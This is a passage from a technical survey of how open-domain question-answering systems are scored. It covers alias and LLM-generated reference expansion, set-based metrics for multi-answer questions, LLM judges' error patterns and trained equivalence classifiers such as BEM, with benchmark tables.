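Collecting more wordings by asking more people is expensive, and people tend to repeat each other. Even with five annotators per test question, Natural Questions has only 1.74 references per question by Si and colleagues' count. Someone who highlights "Lenin" in a passage has no reason to write down "Vladimir Ilyich Ulyanov" as well. For CoQA, Reddy and colleagues made the extra annotators guess the original answer and then showed it to them, because later questions in the conversation depended on it.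 In a pilot, this raised agreement between annotators by 5.4 points of F1. It presumably also made the references more alike, and so less useful for covering different wordings.

Si and colleagues instead used Freebase, a large knowledge base that lists alternative names for people, places and things. They looked up each reference answer and added every alias they found. For "Sun Life Stadium", for example, they added "Joe Robbie Stadium", "Pro Player Park" and "Land Shark Stadium". For TriviaQA, they mainly used the Wikipedia aliases that come with the dataset. They tested a BERT-based system that extracts answers from retrieved Wikipedia passages and scored it by exact match.

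The aliases were also used in training. The system learns from retrieved passages that contain the answer, and with aliases, a passage counts if it contains any of the answer's names.

| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| References per question, before and after | 1.7 → 13.0 | 1.0 → 14.0 | 1.0 → 5.6 |
| Original answers that had aliases | 72% | 88% | 32% |
| EM with original references | 34.9 | 49.9 | 18.9 |
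| EM with expanded references | 36.4 | 54.7 | 19.6 |
| EM with original references, after training with aliases | 35.8 | 50.0 | 18.3 |
| EM with expanded references, after training with aliases | 37.2 | 55.9 | 18.9 |
| Newly accepted test answers that were correct (of 50) | 48 | 50 | 47 |
| Newly added training examples that were correct (of 50) | 48 | 41 | 31 |

The gain from expanded references is largest on TriviaQA, where most answers are named entities. In a separate run on TriviaQA, adding aliases from Wikipedia raised exact match by 4.8 points, compared with 2.4 for Freebase, because more of the answers are Wikipedia titles.

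Almost all the newly accepted answers were correct. One debatable case was the question of who sang "Tell Me Something Good". The reference was "Rufus and Chaka Khan", and the system answered "Rufus", the band Chaka Khan belonged to.

The same kind of expansion was much less reliable in training, at least on SQuAD. One SQuAD question asks for the semi-official nickname of Everton football club. The reference is "the people's club", but the alias list adds "Everton F. C.", so any passage that mentions the club becomes a training example. In testing, that alias does harm only if a system gives it as the answer, which is unlikely. When a question asks for a specific name, another name for the same thing is not a correct answer. Si and colleagues suspect that SQuAD has many such questions because its writers worked from Wikipedia paragraphs, which often open with a list of names.

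### Variants written by a language model

Exact match with a longer alias list still fails on answers written as sentences, and containment fails when the answer is shorter than the reference. *MINED* (2025) gives the example of "Messi", which scores 0 by containment against "Lionel Messi". Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Return of EM*, combine containment with variants written by a language model. They had noticed that answers are reworded in different ways depending on their type. Dates are reordered and abbreviated, durations are given in other units, and people's middle names are dropped.

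Their method has four steps:

1. An off-the-shelf tagger, spaCy, assigns the reference to one of 18 entity types, such as person, date or money, or to a residual category.
2. InstructGPT, a language model from OpenAI, receives an instruction to supply other correct forms, followed by eight example questions of that type with hand-written lists of variants. Rarer types share a set of examples. The length of the example lists controls how many variants the model writes.
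3. The variants join the original references in a stored list.
4. Containment match grades every candidate against that list, with no further use of the language model.

Lee and colleagues tested this on EVOUNA, a collection of human verdicts on five systems' answers to 3,020 Natural Questions and 1,938 TriviaQA questions. The table shows averages over the five systems. The reported figures are each evaluator's agreement with humans and the score it gives each system. The two error rates can be calculated from these figures, because their sum is 100% minus the agreement and their difference is the gap between the evaluator's score and the human score.

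| Evaluator | NQ: agreement | NQ: false rejections | NQ: false acceptances | TriviaQA: agreement | TriviaQA: false rejections | TriviaQA: false acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment, original references | 84.1% | 14.9% | 0.9% | 86.8% | 13.0% | 0.3% |
| With Freebase aliases | 85.0% | 13.4% | 1.7% | 88.9% | 10.3% | 0.8% |
| With Wikipedia aliases | – | – | – | 91.6% | 8.1% | 0.3% |
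| With generated variants, no examples | 82.0% | 8.4% | 9.6% | 88.6% | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| With generated variants, examples by entity type | 87.9% | 6.8% | 5.4% | 92.8% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| InstructGPT as judge | 88.1% | 2.0% | 9.9% | 95.3% | 1.0% | 3.7% |

Knowledge-base aliases add very few false acceptances but leave most of the false rejections. Unguided generation removes many more false rejections, but on Natural Questions it adds so many false acceptances that it does worse than no expansion. The examples by entity type reduce both kinds of error, with shorter lists than Freebase's. They average 8.9 references per question on Natural Questions, compared with 14.3 for Freebase, and 4.3 compared with 14.9 on TriviaQA.

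On Natural Questions, the guided lists and the LLM judge agree with humans about equally often but make different mistakes. The judge rarely rejects a correct answer but accepts many wrong ones, so it overstates the five systems' scores by eight points on average, while the guided lists understate them by about one point. On TriviaQA, the judge is clearly better.

Expanding the references also corrected a ranking. With the original references, containment scored FiD above ChatGPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, 59.1% to 58.1%, whereas human evaluators scored ChatGPT-3.5 higher, 73.0% to 68.9%. The guided lists raised ChatGPT-3.5's score by 14.5 points and FiD's by 8, because FiD's short answers already resembled the references. With these lists, containment ranked all five systems in the same order as the human evaluators on both datasets.

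Plain exact match works very poorly on the newer systems. On Natural Questions, its agreement with humans falls from 86.9% on FiD's short answers to 20.1% on BingChat's. It rejected all of BingChat's answers, 79.9% of which were correct, so it agreed with humans only on the 20.1% that were wrong. Containment with the original references agrees with humans on 82.7% of the same answers.

Lee and colleagues read 50 Natural Questions verdicts that expansion with guided variants had corrected and 50 that it had made wrong. In 43 of the corrected cases, the evaluator had rejected a correct answer because its form differed from the reference, as with "Shirley Jones" for "Shirley Mae Jones". The other seven corrections depended on the model's knowledge, for example that Sheev Palpatine in *Star Wars* is also Emperor Palpatine. Three of the apparent new errors were mistakes by the human annotators.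 The other 47 came from faulty variants, mostly of dates. For the reference "September 19, 2017", the model had added "2017", so the evaluator accepted the wrong answer "September 5th, 2017".

The prompts encourage this because their hand-written examples include bare years for dates, such as "2009" for "January 12, 2009", and first names for people, such as "Gary" for "Gary Oldman". Under containment, the answer "Gary Cooper" would also count as correct. A sensible fix would be to drop variants that are less specific than the reference, or to accept them only as exact matches. This would reject some vague answers that a lenient marking rule accepts.

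Stored lists can save a little money. Expansion was a one-time cost of $1.93 for Natural Questions and $1.11 for TriviaQA, while the judge cost about $0.50 and $0.32 for each system, so the lists become cheaper from the fourth system onwards. Reproducibility seems a better reason to use them, because everyone who uses the same published list gets the same verdicts, and a reader can trace each acceptance to a particular string. An open model can also write the lists. With Llama-2 13B in place of InstructGPT, guided lists reached 88.9% agreement on Natural Questions, compared with 84.8% for the same model as a judge. On TriviaQA, the judge's agreement was a point higher.

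### Answers that lists miss

Lists work best for names, which have a limited number of forms, unlike quantities. For *IfQA*, a benchmark of questions about imagined changes to real events, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) added "five" as an alternative to "5" and a standard form for dates. They gave up on listing units because "5 billion" is also "5,000 million" and "5,000,000 thousand", and kept to the unit in the source passage. Bulian and colleagues found a SQuAD answer of "0.5–1.4 m" that had an F1 of 0 against the reference "50–140 cm". A scorer that converts both to a common unit and compares the values would handle all such cases with one rule.

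Aliases from a knowledge base help little with numbers and dates. Language models do better. Lee and colleagues used them to generate an average of 15 forms for each date in Natural Questions, compared with four from Freebase. But some date expressions cannot go on a fixed list. Bulian and colleagues note that "4 months ago" was a correct answer to "When were the last Olympics?" only in June 2022.

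There is also no fixed set of paraphrases for an answer. One Natural Questions reference places a muscle "beneath the pectoralis major", and a system answered "under the pectoralis major muscle". A language model can write a few such variants in advance, but it cannot produce every possible wording, especially for longer answers. Even a complete list of wordings would not prevent every false rejection. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (2021) examined answers that did not match the references but that human raters called definitely correct, and attributed 60% of them to equivalent wordings. Many of the others differed from the reference in substance.

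Adding more wordings also cannot repair a reference that has gone out of date. *CFMatch* (2024) discusses a dataset from 2016 that asks for the tallest building in the world and stores "Burj Khalifa", and it offers an optional step that looks up further names in Wikipedia. A fresh lookup helps when only the name has changed. Sun Life Stadium, for instance, became Hard Rock Stadium in 2016, and an older alias list would lack the new name. But once a taller building opens, every alias of the Burj Khalifa, such as "Burj Dubai", refers to the wrong building. Lee and colleagues mention that a language model with more recent knowledge might add the new answer, but they leave this to future work. The old answer would still earn full marks until someone deleted it, because under the maximum rule an added reference cannot cancel an existing one.

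## Questions with several different correct answers

The question about the world's tallest building has one correct answer at a time, but other questions have several at once. Datasets often store the answers to all these questions as plain lists of strings, even though scoring a candidate answer fairly depends on why the list has more than one entry.

| Why there are several answers | Example | Datasets | Fitting score |
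|---|---|---|---|
| The question is ambiguous | Who was the ruler of France in 1830? | AmbigQA, ASQA | Any-of maximum for a short answer, reference recall for a long one |
| The answer changes with time or place | What is the tallest building in the world? | SituatedQA | Any-of maximum over the references that apply |
| The answer can be more or less detailed | When did the Berlin Wall fall? | GRANOLA | Maximum, with less credit for vaguer references |
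| The question asks for a list | Which countries border Switzerland? | QAMPARI, QUEST | Set precision, recall and F1, or all-or-nothing |
| The question is open-ended | Why do so many drugs cause dry mouth? | ELI5 | Recall of the reference's main claims |

### Ambiguity, time, detail and open-ended questions

AmbigQA takes questions from NQ-Open and gives an answer for each plausible reading, each with a reworded question that has only that answer. The maximum rule is fair for short answers here, since a system that replies "Charles X" has answered one reading of the France question correctly.

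ASQA requires a long answer that covers every reading of the question. *CitePretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test whether models can cite their training documents, and scores answers by reference recall, the share of reference answers that appear as exact strings in the candidate. An answer that mentions only Charles X gets 0.5. The score misses reworded answers and isn't lowered by wrong names that appear alongside correct ones.

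SituatedQA attaches a date or a place to each question, and the correct answer depends on it. An evaluator for such questions should discard the references that don't apply before taking the maximum score. Benchmark makers can avoid the problem by writing questions whose answers don't change. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 900 research tasks for AI agents that search the web, does this by naming a date or a fixed source, such as the 2020 census, in each task. The stored answers can still go out of date if the source pages change or vanish.

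GRANOLA stores answers at several levels of detail, from specific to general. For the Berlin Wall, these might be "9 November 1989", "November 1989" and "1989". Giving each reference $r$ a weight $w_r$ that falls as the reference gets vaguer turns the maximum rule into

$$S(c, R) = \max_{r \in R} w_r \, s(c, r)$$

With weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.3, the candidate "1989" earns 0.3. The string comparison $s$ has to be stricter than containment, or "10 November 1989" would earn 0.6 even though the day is wrong.

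Careful question writing also removes some of this ambiguity. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (Xu, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write questions from web text. The prompt rules out questions with several answers and requires each question to specify the expected level of detail, for example by asking for a decade, a year or a city instead of "when" or "where". Yet its first worked example is "Where is the Great Barrier Reef located?", with the answer "Coral Sea, off the coast of Queensland, Australia", so a grader could reasonably accept or reject "Australia".

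Open-ended questions have no definite set of answers. ELI5, for example, is a collection of questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Huang and colleagues take three claims from each ELI5 reference answer and use an entailment model to check how many of them the candidate answer supports. In one of their examples, a candidate answer described how common dry mouth is as a side effect but didn't explain the cause, and scored 0. Measuring precision would make little sense here, because a good explanation can include many true claims that are not in the reference.

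### One answer under every rule

Suppose the reference set is A, B, C and D, and the candidate lists A, B, C and E. Let $n$ be the number of items in the candidate, $g$ the number of different correct answers in the reference set, and $m$ the number of matches between them. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{m}{n}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{m}{g}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2m}{n+g}$$

These are the word-overlap formulas with whole answers in place of words. All-or-nothing scoring gives 1 if $m = n = g$ and 0 otherwise. The table shows this candidate in the third row, with four others for comparison. The "strict any-of" rule accepts a candidate with at least one correct item and no wrong ones.

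| Candidate | Any-of | Strict any-of | Recall | Precision | F1 | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0 |
| A, B, C, E | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0 |
| A, B, C, D | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

An answer that lists A, B, C and E scores 1, 0.75 or 0, depending on the scoring rule. Reference recall gives it the same score as an answer that lists only A, B and C, because adding E does not lower recall.

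F1 penalises wrong items, but it doesn't always make guessing a bad strategy. Suppose a system considers adding one more item that has a probability $p$ of being a correct answer it has not yet listed. Its expected F1 goes from $2m/(n+g)$ to $2(m+p)/(n+g+1)$, which is an improvement whenever

$$p > \frac{m}{n+g} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

F1 rewards adding guesses more when a system's list is weaker. A system that has listed A, B and C raises its F1 on average by adding any guess with a better than 43% chance of being right, while one that has listed only A gains from a guess with a 21% chance. Gupta and colleagues write that F1 "strictly penalizes" systems that output many guesses to raise recall, but that is true only of wild guesses.

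### Matching items without double counting

The formulas don't specify how to count matches. Consider the question "Who was US president during 1963?", with John F. Kennedy and Lyndon B. Johnson as references. A candidate answer lists "John F. Kennedy", "JFK" and "Richard Nixon". If the evaluator counts every item that matches some reference, it counts both "John F. Kennedy" and "JFK" and computes a recall of 2/2, although Johnson is missing.

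A sound procedure has five steps:

1. Split the candidate into separate items.
2. Group the references so that each correct answer appears once, with all its wordings attached. Otherwise "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" would count as two answers to find.
3. Decide for each item and each correct answer whether they match, using the best-matching wording.
4. Choose the largest possible set of matching pairs in which no item and no correct answer appears twice.
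5. Compute precision, recall and F1 from the number of pairs.

In the example, this gives one pair, a recall of 1/2 and a precision of 1/3. A benchmark can avoid penalizing repetition by merging "JFK" with "John F. Kennedy" first, which raises precision to 1/2.

Step 4 matters when an item could match two answers. Suppose the references are George H. W. Bush and George W. Bush, and the candidate lists "George Bush" and "George W. Bush". An evaluator that works down the list might pair "George Bush" with George W. Bush, leaving the second item unmatched. An evaluator that looks for the largest set of pairs would match both items. The marking rule in step 3 determines whether "George Bush" deserves credit.

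*DeepSearchQA* uses a single call to an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which returns true or false for each reference answer and a separate list of extra answers. Each reference counts at most once, so repeated answers cannot inflate recall. However, repeats are probably not penalized either, because a second wording of a correct answer is not an extra answer. Gupta and colleagues nonetheless describe removing duplicates as one of the skills the benchmark tests, and they list failure to do so among the causes of low precision.

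Matching is trivial if the items have unique identifiers. In *MExAS* (2026), an agent must find every document in a collection that meets a condition, such as all medical papers reporting kidney injury as a reaction to a drug. The correct documents make up 3.7% to 8.4% of each collection. An agent that returned every document would have perfect recall but an F1 of only 0.07 to 0.15.

### F1 and all-or-nothing on research tasks

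*DeepSearchQA* includes single-answer and list questions, and it reports F1 alongside four categories of response. The table covers four systems from 2025, and its "some found" column is 100% minus the other three categories.

| System | All found, no extras | All found, with extras | Some found | None found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1% | 10.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% | 81.9 |
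| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 8.1% | 12.6% | 14.1% | 79.0 |
| GPT-5 | 59.4% | 6.6% | 14.1% | 19.9% | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6% | 9.9% | 20.8% | 12.8% | 76.9 |

The ranking of the last two systems depends on the score. GPT-5 gave more perfect answers but also failed completely more often, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview was more often partly right. The difference in perfect answers is within the margin of error, about three points for each system. Which score to prefer depends on the use. Someone checking a list of drug interactions may need every interaction, while someone collecting leads for further research will be happy with most of them.

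Such a benchmark needs to score single-answer questions differently. For "Who won the 1994 World Cup?", the answer "Brazil and Italy" would get an F1 of 0.67 under the set formula. Gupta and colleagues treat this answer as a failure, because naming both finalists avoids the question.

### Answers more or less specific than the reference

Storing references at every level of detail takes a lot of work. Yao and Barbosa (2024), in *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment*, instead compare the candidate with the existing reference to see which contains more information. GPT-3.5 first combines the question with each answer to form a statement, such as "The TV show The Curse of Oak Island is filmed on Oak Island". It then tests in both directions whether one statement entails the other, meaning that the second must be true whenever the first is.

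| Result of the two tests | Example, with "Oak Island" as the reference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Each entails the other | "On Oak Island" | Equivalent |
| Only the candidate entails the reference | "On Oak Island, a small island off the coast of Nova Scotia, Canada" | More informative, accepted |
| Only the reference entails the candidate | "Nova Scotia, Canada" | Less informative, accepted |
| Neither entails the other | "Vancouver Island" | Wrong |

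Yao and Barbosa tested this on EVOUNA, a collection of human verdicts on five systems that Lee, Lee and colleagues had also used for their generated variants. The table shows average agreement with humans on the Natural Questions part.

| Evaluator | All five systems | FiD (short answers) | BingChat (long answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical match | 83.9% | 89.7% | 82.3% |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 82.1% | 93.6% | 69.5% |
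| GPT-3.5 as judge, best of several prompts | 85.9% | 93.9% | 80.4% |
| Entailment with smaller models | 84.8% | 88.5% | 82.0% |
| Entailment with GPT-3.5 | 90.0% | 92.5% | 88.1% |
| A second human | 96.2% | 96.3% | 95.5% |

Entailment helps little with FiD, which copies short answers from a passage, but helps a great deal with BingChat's long answers. The same model does much better at comparing two plain statements than at grading a long answer directly. On TriviaQA, entailment averaged 94.2%, compared with 90.5% for the GPT-3.5 judge. Accepting answers that are not strictly equivalent to the reference answer raised the systems' measured accuracy by 10.1% on Natural Questions and 6.5% on TriviaQA.

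Accepting every answer the reference entails is lenient, since "somewhere in North America" would also pass, so Yao and Barbosa also tried partial marks. They had GPT-3.5 explain step by step how the candidate follows from the reference, including any outside knowledge required, and then either rate the difficulty of the inference or count the steps. Both methods separated the answers humans accepted from those they rejected with an area under the ROC curve of 0.91. Asking GPT-3.5 for a score on a five-point scale gave 0.88, and word-overlap F1 gave 0.78.

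Entailment is less suitable for lists. Suppose the reference statement names A, B, C and D. It entails the incomplete answer A, B and C, so the evaluator accepts that answer as less informative. An answer that adds a wrong item, E, to the full list entails the reference, so the evaluator accepts it as more informative. Of these examples, only A, B, C and E fails, because neither it nor the reference entails the other. A hedged answer can also pass, because the reference "London" strictly entails "London or Dublin". A language model might not follow strict logic in such cases, but the definition itself does not rule these answers out. Yao and Barbosa limit their claims to factual questions with fairly short answers, and consider it unclear how well the method would work for answers with several parts.

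Accepting less specific answers also conflicts with some marking rules. Thakur and colleagues told their human graders to reject "December" if the reference was "December 20", but their best judges often accepted such answers. GPT-4 Turbo rejected only 33.9% of the underspecified answers and Llama-3 70B only 23.3%, while both rejected more than 96% of answers that named a wrong entity. In *Beyond Case Law*, the judge made the opposite error, rejecting vague answers that humans accepted. Without an instruction on how specific an answer must be, a judge evidently can't be relied on to apply the intended standard.

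### What a judge needs to know about the list

An LLM judge's prompt has to specify whether the references are different wordings of one answer, alternative answers or parts of a list, unless the question's wording makes this clear. Published prompts vary a good deal on this point. The two shorter prompts that Thakur and colleagues tested just list the references. A longer one applies the strict any-of rule, under which the candidate must match "at least one" reference and, if it gives several answers, each must match a reference. The judge in *Return or Revise?* accepts a candidate equivalent to one accepted answer and gives no credit for partial overlaps.

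The prompt in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) was meant for wordy answers. It accepts a response if any part of it agrees with the correct answer, unless the response also contradicts that answer or agrees with a stored incorrect one. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, has a prompt for questions with one correct answer, which rejects a response for any inconsistency with that answer. Xu and colleagues distinguish questions with one definitive answer from those with several. When there are several, the judge must check the response against the reference and the source text, but the prompt doesn't specify whether one answer is enough. Gupta and colleagues label each question as "Single Answer" or "Set Answer", and for a set the judge must look for every item.

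The next table applies each set of instructions literally to a question whose references are A, B, C and D.

| Prompt | Candidate: A | Candidate: A, B, C, E | Candidate: A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues, short | Unclear | Unclear | Correct |
| Thakur and colleagues, with guidelines | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |
| *Return or Revise?* | Correct | Incorrect | Unclear |
| *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* | Correct | Correct | Correct |
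| *BrowseComp-Plus* | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct |
| Xu and colleagues | Unclear | Incorrect | Correct |
| Gupta and colleagues, set answer | 1 of 4 found | 3 of 4 found, 1 extra | 4 of 4 found |

Several of these prompts would fail on a different kind of reference set, though none is wrong for the questions its designers had in mind. The case marked unclear for *Return or Revise?* could arise in practice. Its answering prompt includes an instruction to separate multiple answers with semicolons. Some Natural Questions references each name only one item from a list, so an answer giving the complete list might not be equivalent to any of them.

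Another advantage of the *DeepSearchQA* prompt is that it asks the judge to report what it found rather than give an overall verdict. A few lines of code can then apply any of the scoring rules, so a benchmark can switch from F1 to all-or-nothing without regrading the answers.

It is hard to tell from existing results how much judges benefit from an explicit instruction to accept an answer that matches any one reference. When Thakur and colleagues compared four prompts on TriviaQA, the three best judges agreed with humans slightly more often when the prompt was more detailed, while the weaker judges got worse. But TriviaQA's references are mostly different wordings of one answer, so accepting a match with any of them was already the natural reading, and the longer prompts also added other rules.

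### Measured errors on lists

Few studies report how often judges misgrade list answers. Gupta and colleagues give no error rate for the judge in *DeepSearchQA*, even though every score in the benchmark depends on that judge.

Thakur and colleagues provide a little evidence. Their example is a question about the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B each correctly rejected about 90% of the answers with too many names, but GPT-4 Turbo rejected 80% of those with too few and Llama-3 70B 60%. Each type made up less than 3% of the 900 annotated answers, or at most about 25, so GPT-4 Turbo rejected no more than four or five more of the answers with too few names than Llama-3 70B did. Both models date from 2024.

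*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) has better data on a related task. Its test set consists of short science answers, each with a checklist of ten elements that the answer may or may not contain. The correct verdict on every element is known because the answers were constructed. On 180 answers, the judge got 4.72% of the element verdicts wrong and credited each answer with an average of 0.46 elements too many, which implies that nearly all of the 85 errors were false acceptances.

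An error of that size would raise recall by 4.6 points on a ten-item list. Its effect on all-or-nothing scoring depends on how many answers are nearly complete, because one false acceptance can give full marks to an answer with only nine of the ten items. Names on a list are probably easier to check than elements of a scientific explanation, so the error rate for ordinary list questions may be lower.

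Judges can also err in the other direction. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark of how well systems remember facts about their users, has categories for incomplete and over-informative answers. One judge, POLLUX, made 77 errors, including 19 where it marked a correct answer as incomplete. Another, DeepSeek-R1, made 96 errors. In 30 it marked a wrong answer as incomplete, which would get undeserved credit under any scheme with partial marks, and in 21 it marked a wrong answer as correct.

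### One reference or the full set

To measure the effect of the reference set directly, one could give the same judge the same candidate answers twice, first with one reference answer and then with all of them. We found no such test for factual questions, though one may well exist.

*CLEV* (2025) compares judges that have all the references in their prompt with judges that have none. Human graders accepted 67.0% of one set of AmbigQA answers. Four judges accepted between 63.0% and 66.0% with all the references, and between 76.0% and 84.7% without any. The references made the judges stricter and brought their totals close to the human one. However, similar totals can hide errors that cancel out, and the comparison doesn't show whether one reference would have worked just as well. *CLEV* also reports that having several references sometimes confuses judges, particularly on TriviaQA.

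The order of the references can also affect a judge's verdict. Thakur and colleagues shuffled them three ways and checked whether each judge's verdict stayed the same. Larger judges were consistent, but most of the smaller ones were not and were more likely to accept an answer if the matching reference came early in the list. For example, Llama-2 7B changed its verdict on "Granite City" as a name for Aberdeen when only the order was different.

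One way around this is to show the judge one reference at a time and combine the verdicts. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tries a version of this in which a judge picks the better of two responses several times, each time with a different reference, and the majority verdict decides. Majority voting suits preferences between responses, but for an any-of question, where matching one reference is enough, it would reject a correct answer that matches only one of several references. The evaluator should instead accept a candidate if it matches any reference.

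When a reference set omits some correct answers, evaluators may wrongly reject them. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, some responses differ from the expected solution but are still valid. Individual LLM judges rejected 25–29% of these, compared with about 5% of the answers that humans had simply labelled correct. The same judges agreed well with humans overall, with a kappa of about 0.8, so high overall agreement does not rule out frequent errors on valid alternatives.

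## Classifiers trained to recognise equivalent answers

A trained classifier can recognise new wordings of the reference answers, but it cannot supply a correct answer that the reference set lacks. Each training example contains a question, a reference answer, a candidate answer and a label for whether the two answers are equivalent. Training adjusts the model to return a probability close to 1 for equivalent pairs and close to 0 for the others.

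To grade a new answer, the classifier reads the question $q$, one reference $r$ and the candidate $c$ together and returns a probability $p(q, r, c)$. The evaluator repeats this for every reference and accepts the candidate if the highest probability reaches a threshold $\tau$, usually 0.5:

$$\max_{r \in R} \; p(q, r, c) \ge \tau$$

As in string matching, an answer receives its highest score across the references, so every added reference gives a wrong answer another chance to be accepted. Suppose a classifier accepts 5% of wrong answers when it sees one reference. With three references and independent mistakes, it would accept about 14%. The real increase is probably smaller because the references for one question usually resemble each other. For an all-of question, the classifier only decides whether one item matches one reference, so another procedure has to split the list and count the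 matches.

### Similarity and equivalence

BERTScore also compares answers with a neural network, but it measures similarity and nobody trained it to give verdicts. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, tested it on the output of 363 machine translation and image captioning systems. It uses BERT, a language model that turns each token of a text into a vector representing the token in its context. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the vectors of candidate token $i$ and reference token $j$. For a candidate of $n$ tokens and a reference of $m$ tokens,

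$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \max_{j} s_{ij}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} \max_{i} s_{ij}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

BERTScore calculates precision, recall and F1 as word-overlap measures do, but uses degrees of similarity instead of exact matches. Synonyms therefore earn credit, but so do words that merely occur in similar contexts. *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) reports that BERTScore often rates "king" and "queen" or "left" and "right" as equivalent, and that fine-tuned classifiers make the same mistake less often.

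A similarity score also needs a threshold, and a good threshold for one dataset can be useless on another. For BLEURT, a similarity score trained on human ratings, *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) chose 0.2 after looking at the distribution of scores, whereas *Revisiting NLI* (2025) used 0.5 for BLEURT, BERTScore and F1 alike. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) also used 0.5, and on each of its 15 tasks BLEURT's accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of what an evaluator that rejects every answer would get. On CoQA, for example, 76.5% of the answers were correct and BLEURT was 23.5% accurate.

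BERTScore performs poorly even with a sensible threshold. On 500 Natural Questions answers from the system Atlas, *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* measured an accuracy of 67.1% for BERTScore and 92.6% for lexical matching. On 500 answers from a chat version of Llama 2, the figures were 73.4% and 93.4%. Humans had accepted only 29.7% of the Llama answers, so an evaluator that rejected all of them would have been 70.3% accurate.

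### BEM and its definition of equivalence

Bulian and colleagues trained a classifier called BEM, short for BERT matching. They first defined when one answer can replace another. A candidate is a good replacement for a reference if, given the question and the source passage,

1. it contains at least the same relevant information, and
2. it adds no misleading or excessive superfluous information.

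This definition is asymmetric. For a SQuAD question about why Warsaw's flora is rich in species, the reference answer is just "location". A system answered "the location of Warsaw within the border region of several big floral regions", which is better than the reference and gets full credit, although its F1 is 0.14. If the two answers were swapped, F1 would be the same, but "location" would be wrong, like any vague answer that omits relevant information.

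To collect realistic training examples, Bulian and colleagues split SQuAD's training questions into five parts and trained five question-answering models, each on four of the parts. Each model then answered the questions in the part it had not seen. Human raters judged the 9,090 answers that did not match the reference. For testing, the raters judged 8,565 pairs of references and non-matching answers from three other systems (BiDAF, XLNet and Luke). When two raters judged the same pair, they agreed 92% of the time.

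| Evaluator | Accuracy on the test pairs, threshold 0.5 | With a threshold tuned on the training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 54.7% | – |
| F1 | 76.0% | 82.9% |
| BERTScore | 70.3% | 70.9% |
| BLEURT | 73.0% | – |
| BEM | 89.7% | 89.8% |
| BEM, symmetric version | 84.6% | – |

Exact match rejects every pair because the test excludes answers that match a reference. BEM comes close to the rate at which raters agree with each other, and tuning its threshold makes almost no difference. A symmetric version of BEM scores five points lower, so the direction of the comparison matters. Tuning the threshold hardly helps BERTScore either, because no threshold separates its scores for equivalent and non-equivalent answers well.

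On XLNet's answers, BEM was 89.3% accurate when given only the two answers and 90.7% when also given the question. The question can determine whether a difference between the answers matters. "Secondary school" is as good as "secondary school teachers" if the question asks what types of teachers are retiring, but not if it asks about schools. Adding the source passage lowered accuracy to 89.5%. Only 2–3% of the examples required a close look at the passage, so the model had few chances to learn how to use it.

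BEM also depends less than F1 on the number of references. The extra references raised the three systems' F1 scores by about 7.5 points but their BEM scores by only about 4. With all references, each system's BEM score was within 1.5 points of the score human raters gave it.

### From short spans to sentences

BEM was trained on answers, usually a few words long, that systems had copied from a Wikipedia passage. On the Natural Questions part of EVOUNA, its accuracy is 93.5% when judging a system that gives short answers, but 73.6% when judging GPT-3.5.

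One likely cause is that extra words in a copied span come from the passage, so they are nearly always true. A classifier trained on such spans therefore gets little training in rejecting false details. A chat model can invent a middle name or an exact date, and Bulian and colleagues report from a small experiment that BEM generally accepts answers with such additions as equivalent. Full-sentence answers also tend to repeat the question, which copied spans rarely do. A wrong sentence can therefore share most of its words with the question and the reference, and the classifier may rate it as equivalent because of that overlap.

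Some figures in *CFMatch* support the same conclusion. Li, Mondal and colleagues retrained a BERT classifier on BEM's data and applied it to answers to NQ-Open questions. It accepted 23.1% of the answers from Flan-T5 XL, which has a terse style, and 82.8% of those from Llama 2 7B. They had no human verdicts on these answers, but considered the classifier's ranking of the models more plausible than exact match's because Llama 2 is newer. The ranking may well be right, but most of the Llama 2 answers that the classifier accepted were probably wrong, since humans accepted 29.7% of the Natural Questions answers from a chat version of Llama 2 in the sample of 500.

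A trained classifier can misjudge answers to a new kind of question even if the answers stay short. ROPES is a reading-comprehension dataset that asks about causes and effects, and many of its questions offer a choice between two options. BEM disagreed with human verdicts on 702 of 1,688 answers, often because it accepted "less" for "more" or "Thursday" for "Wednesday". F1 disagreed on only 51 with a threshold of 0.5, but on 303 with a threshold of 0.3, so its success depended on a lucky choice of threshold.

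As a workaround for long answers, Bulian and colleagues suggest having a reading-comprehension model shorten both answers before BEM compares them. This would make the text more like BEM's training data, although the shortening could introduce errors.

### Rules from quiz competitions

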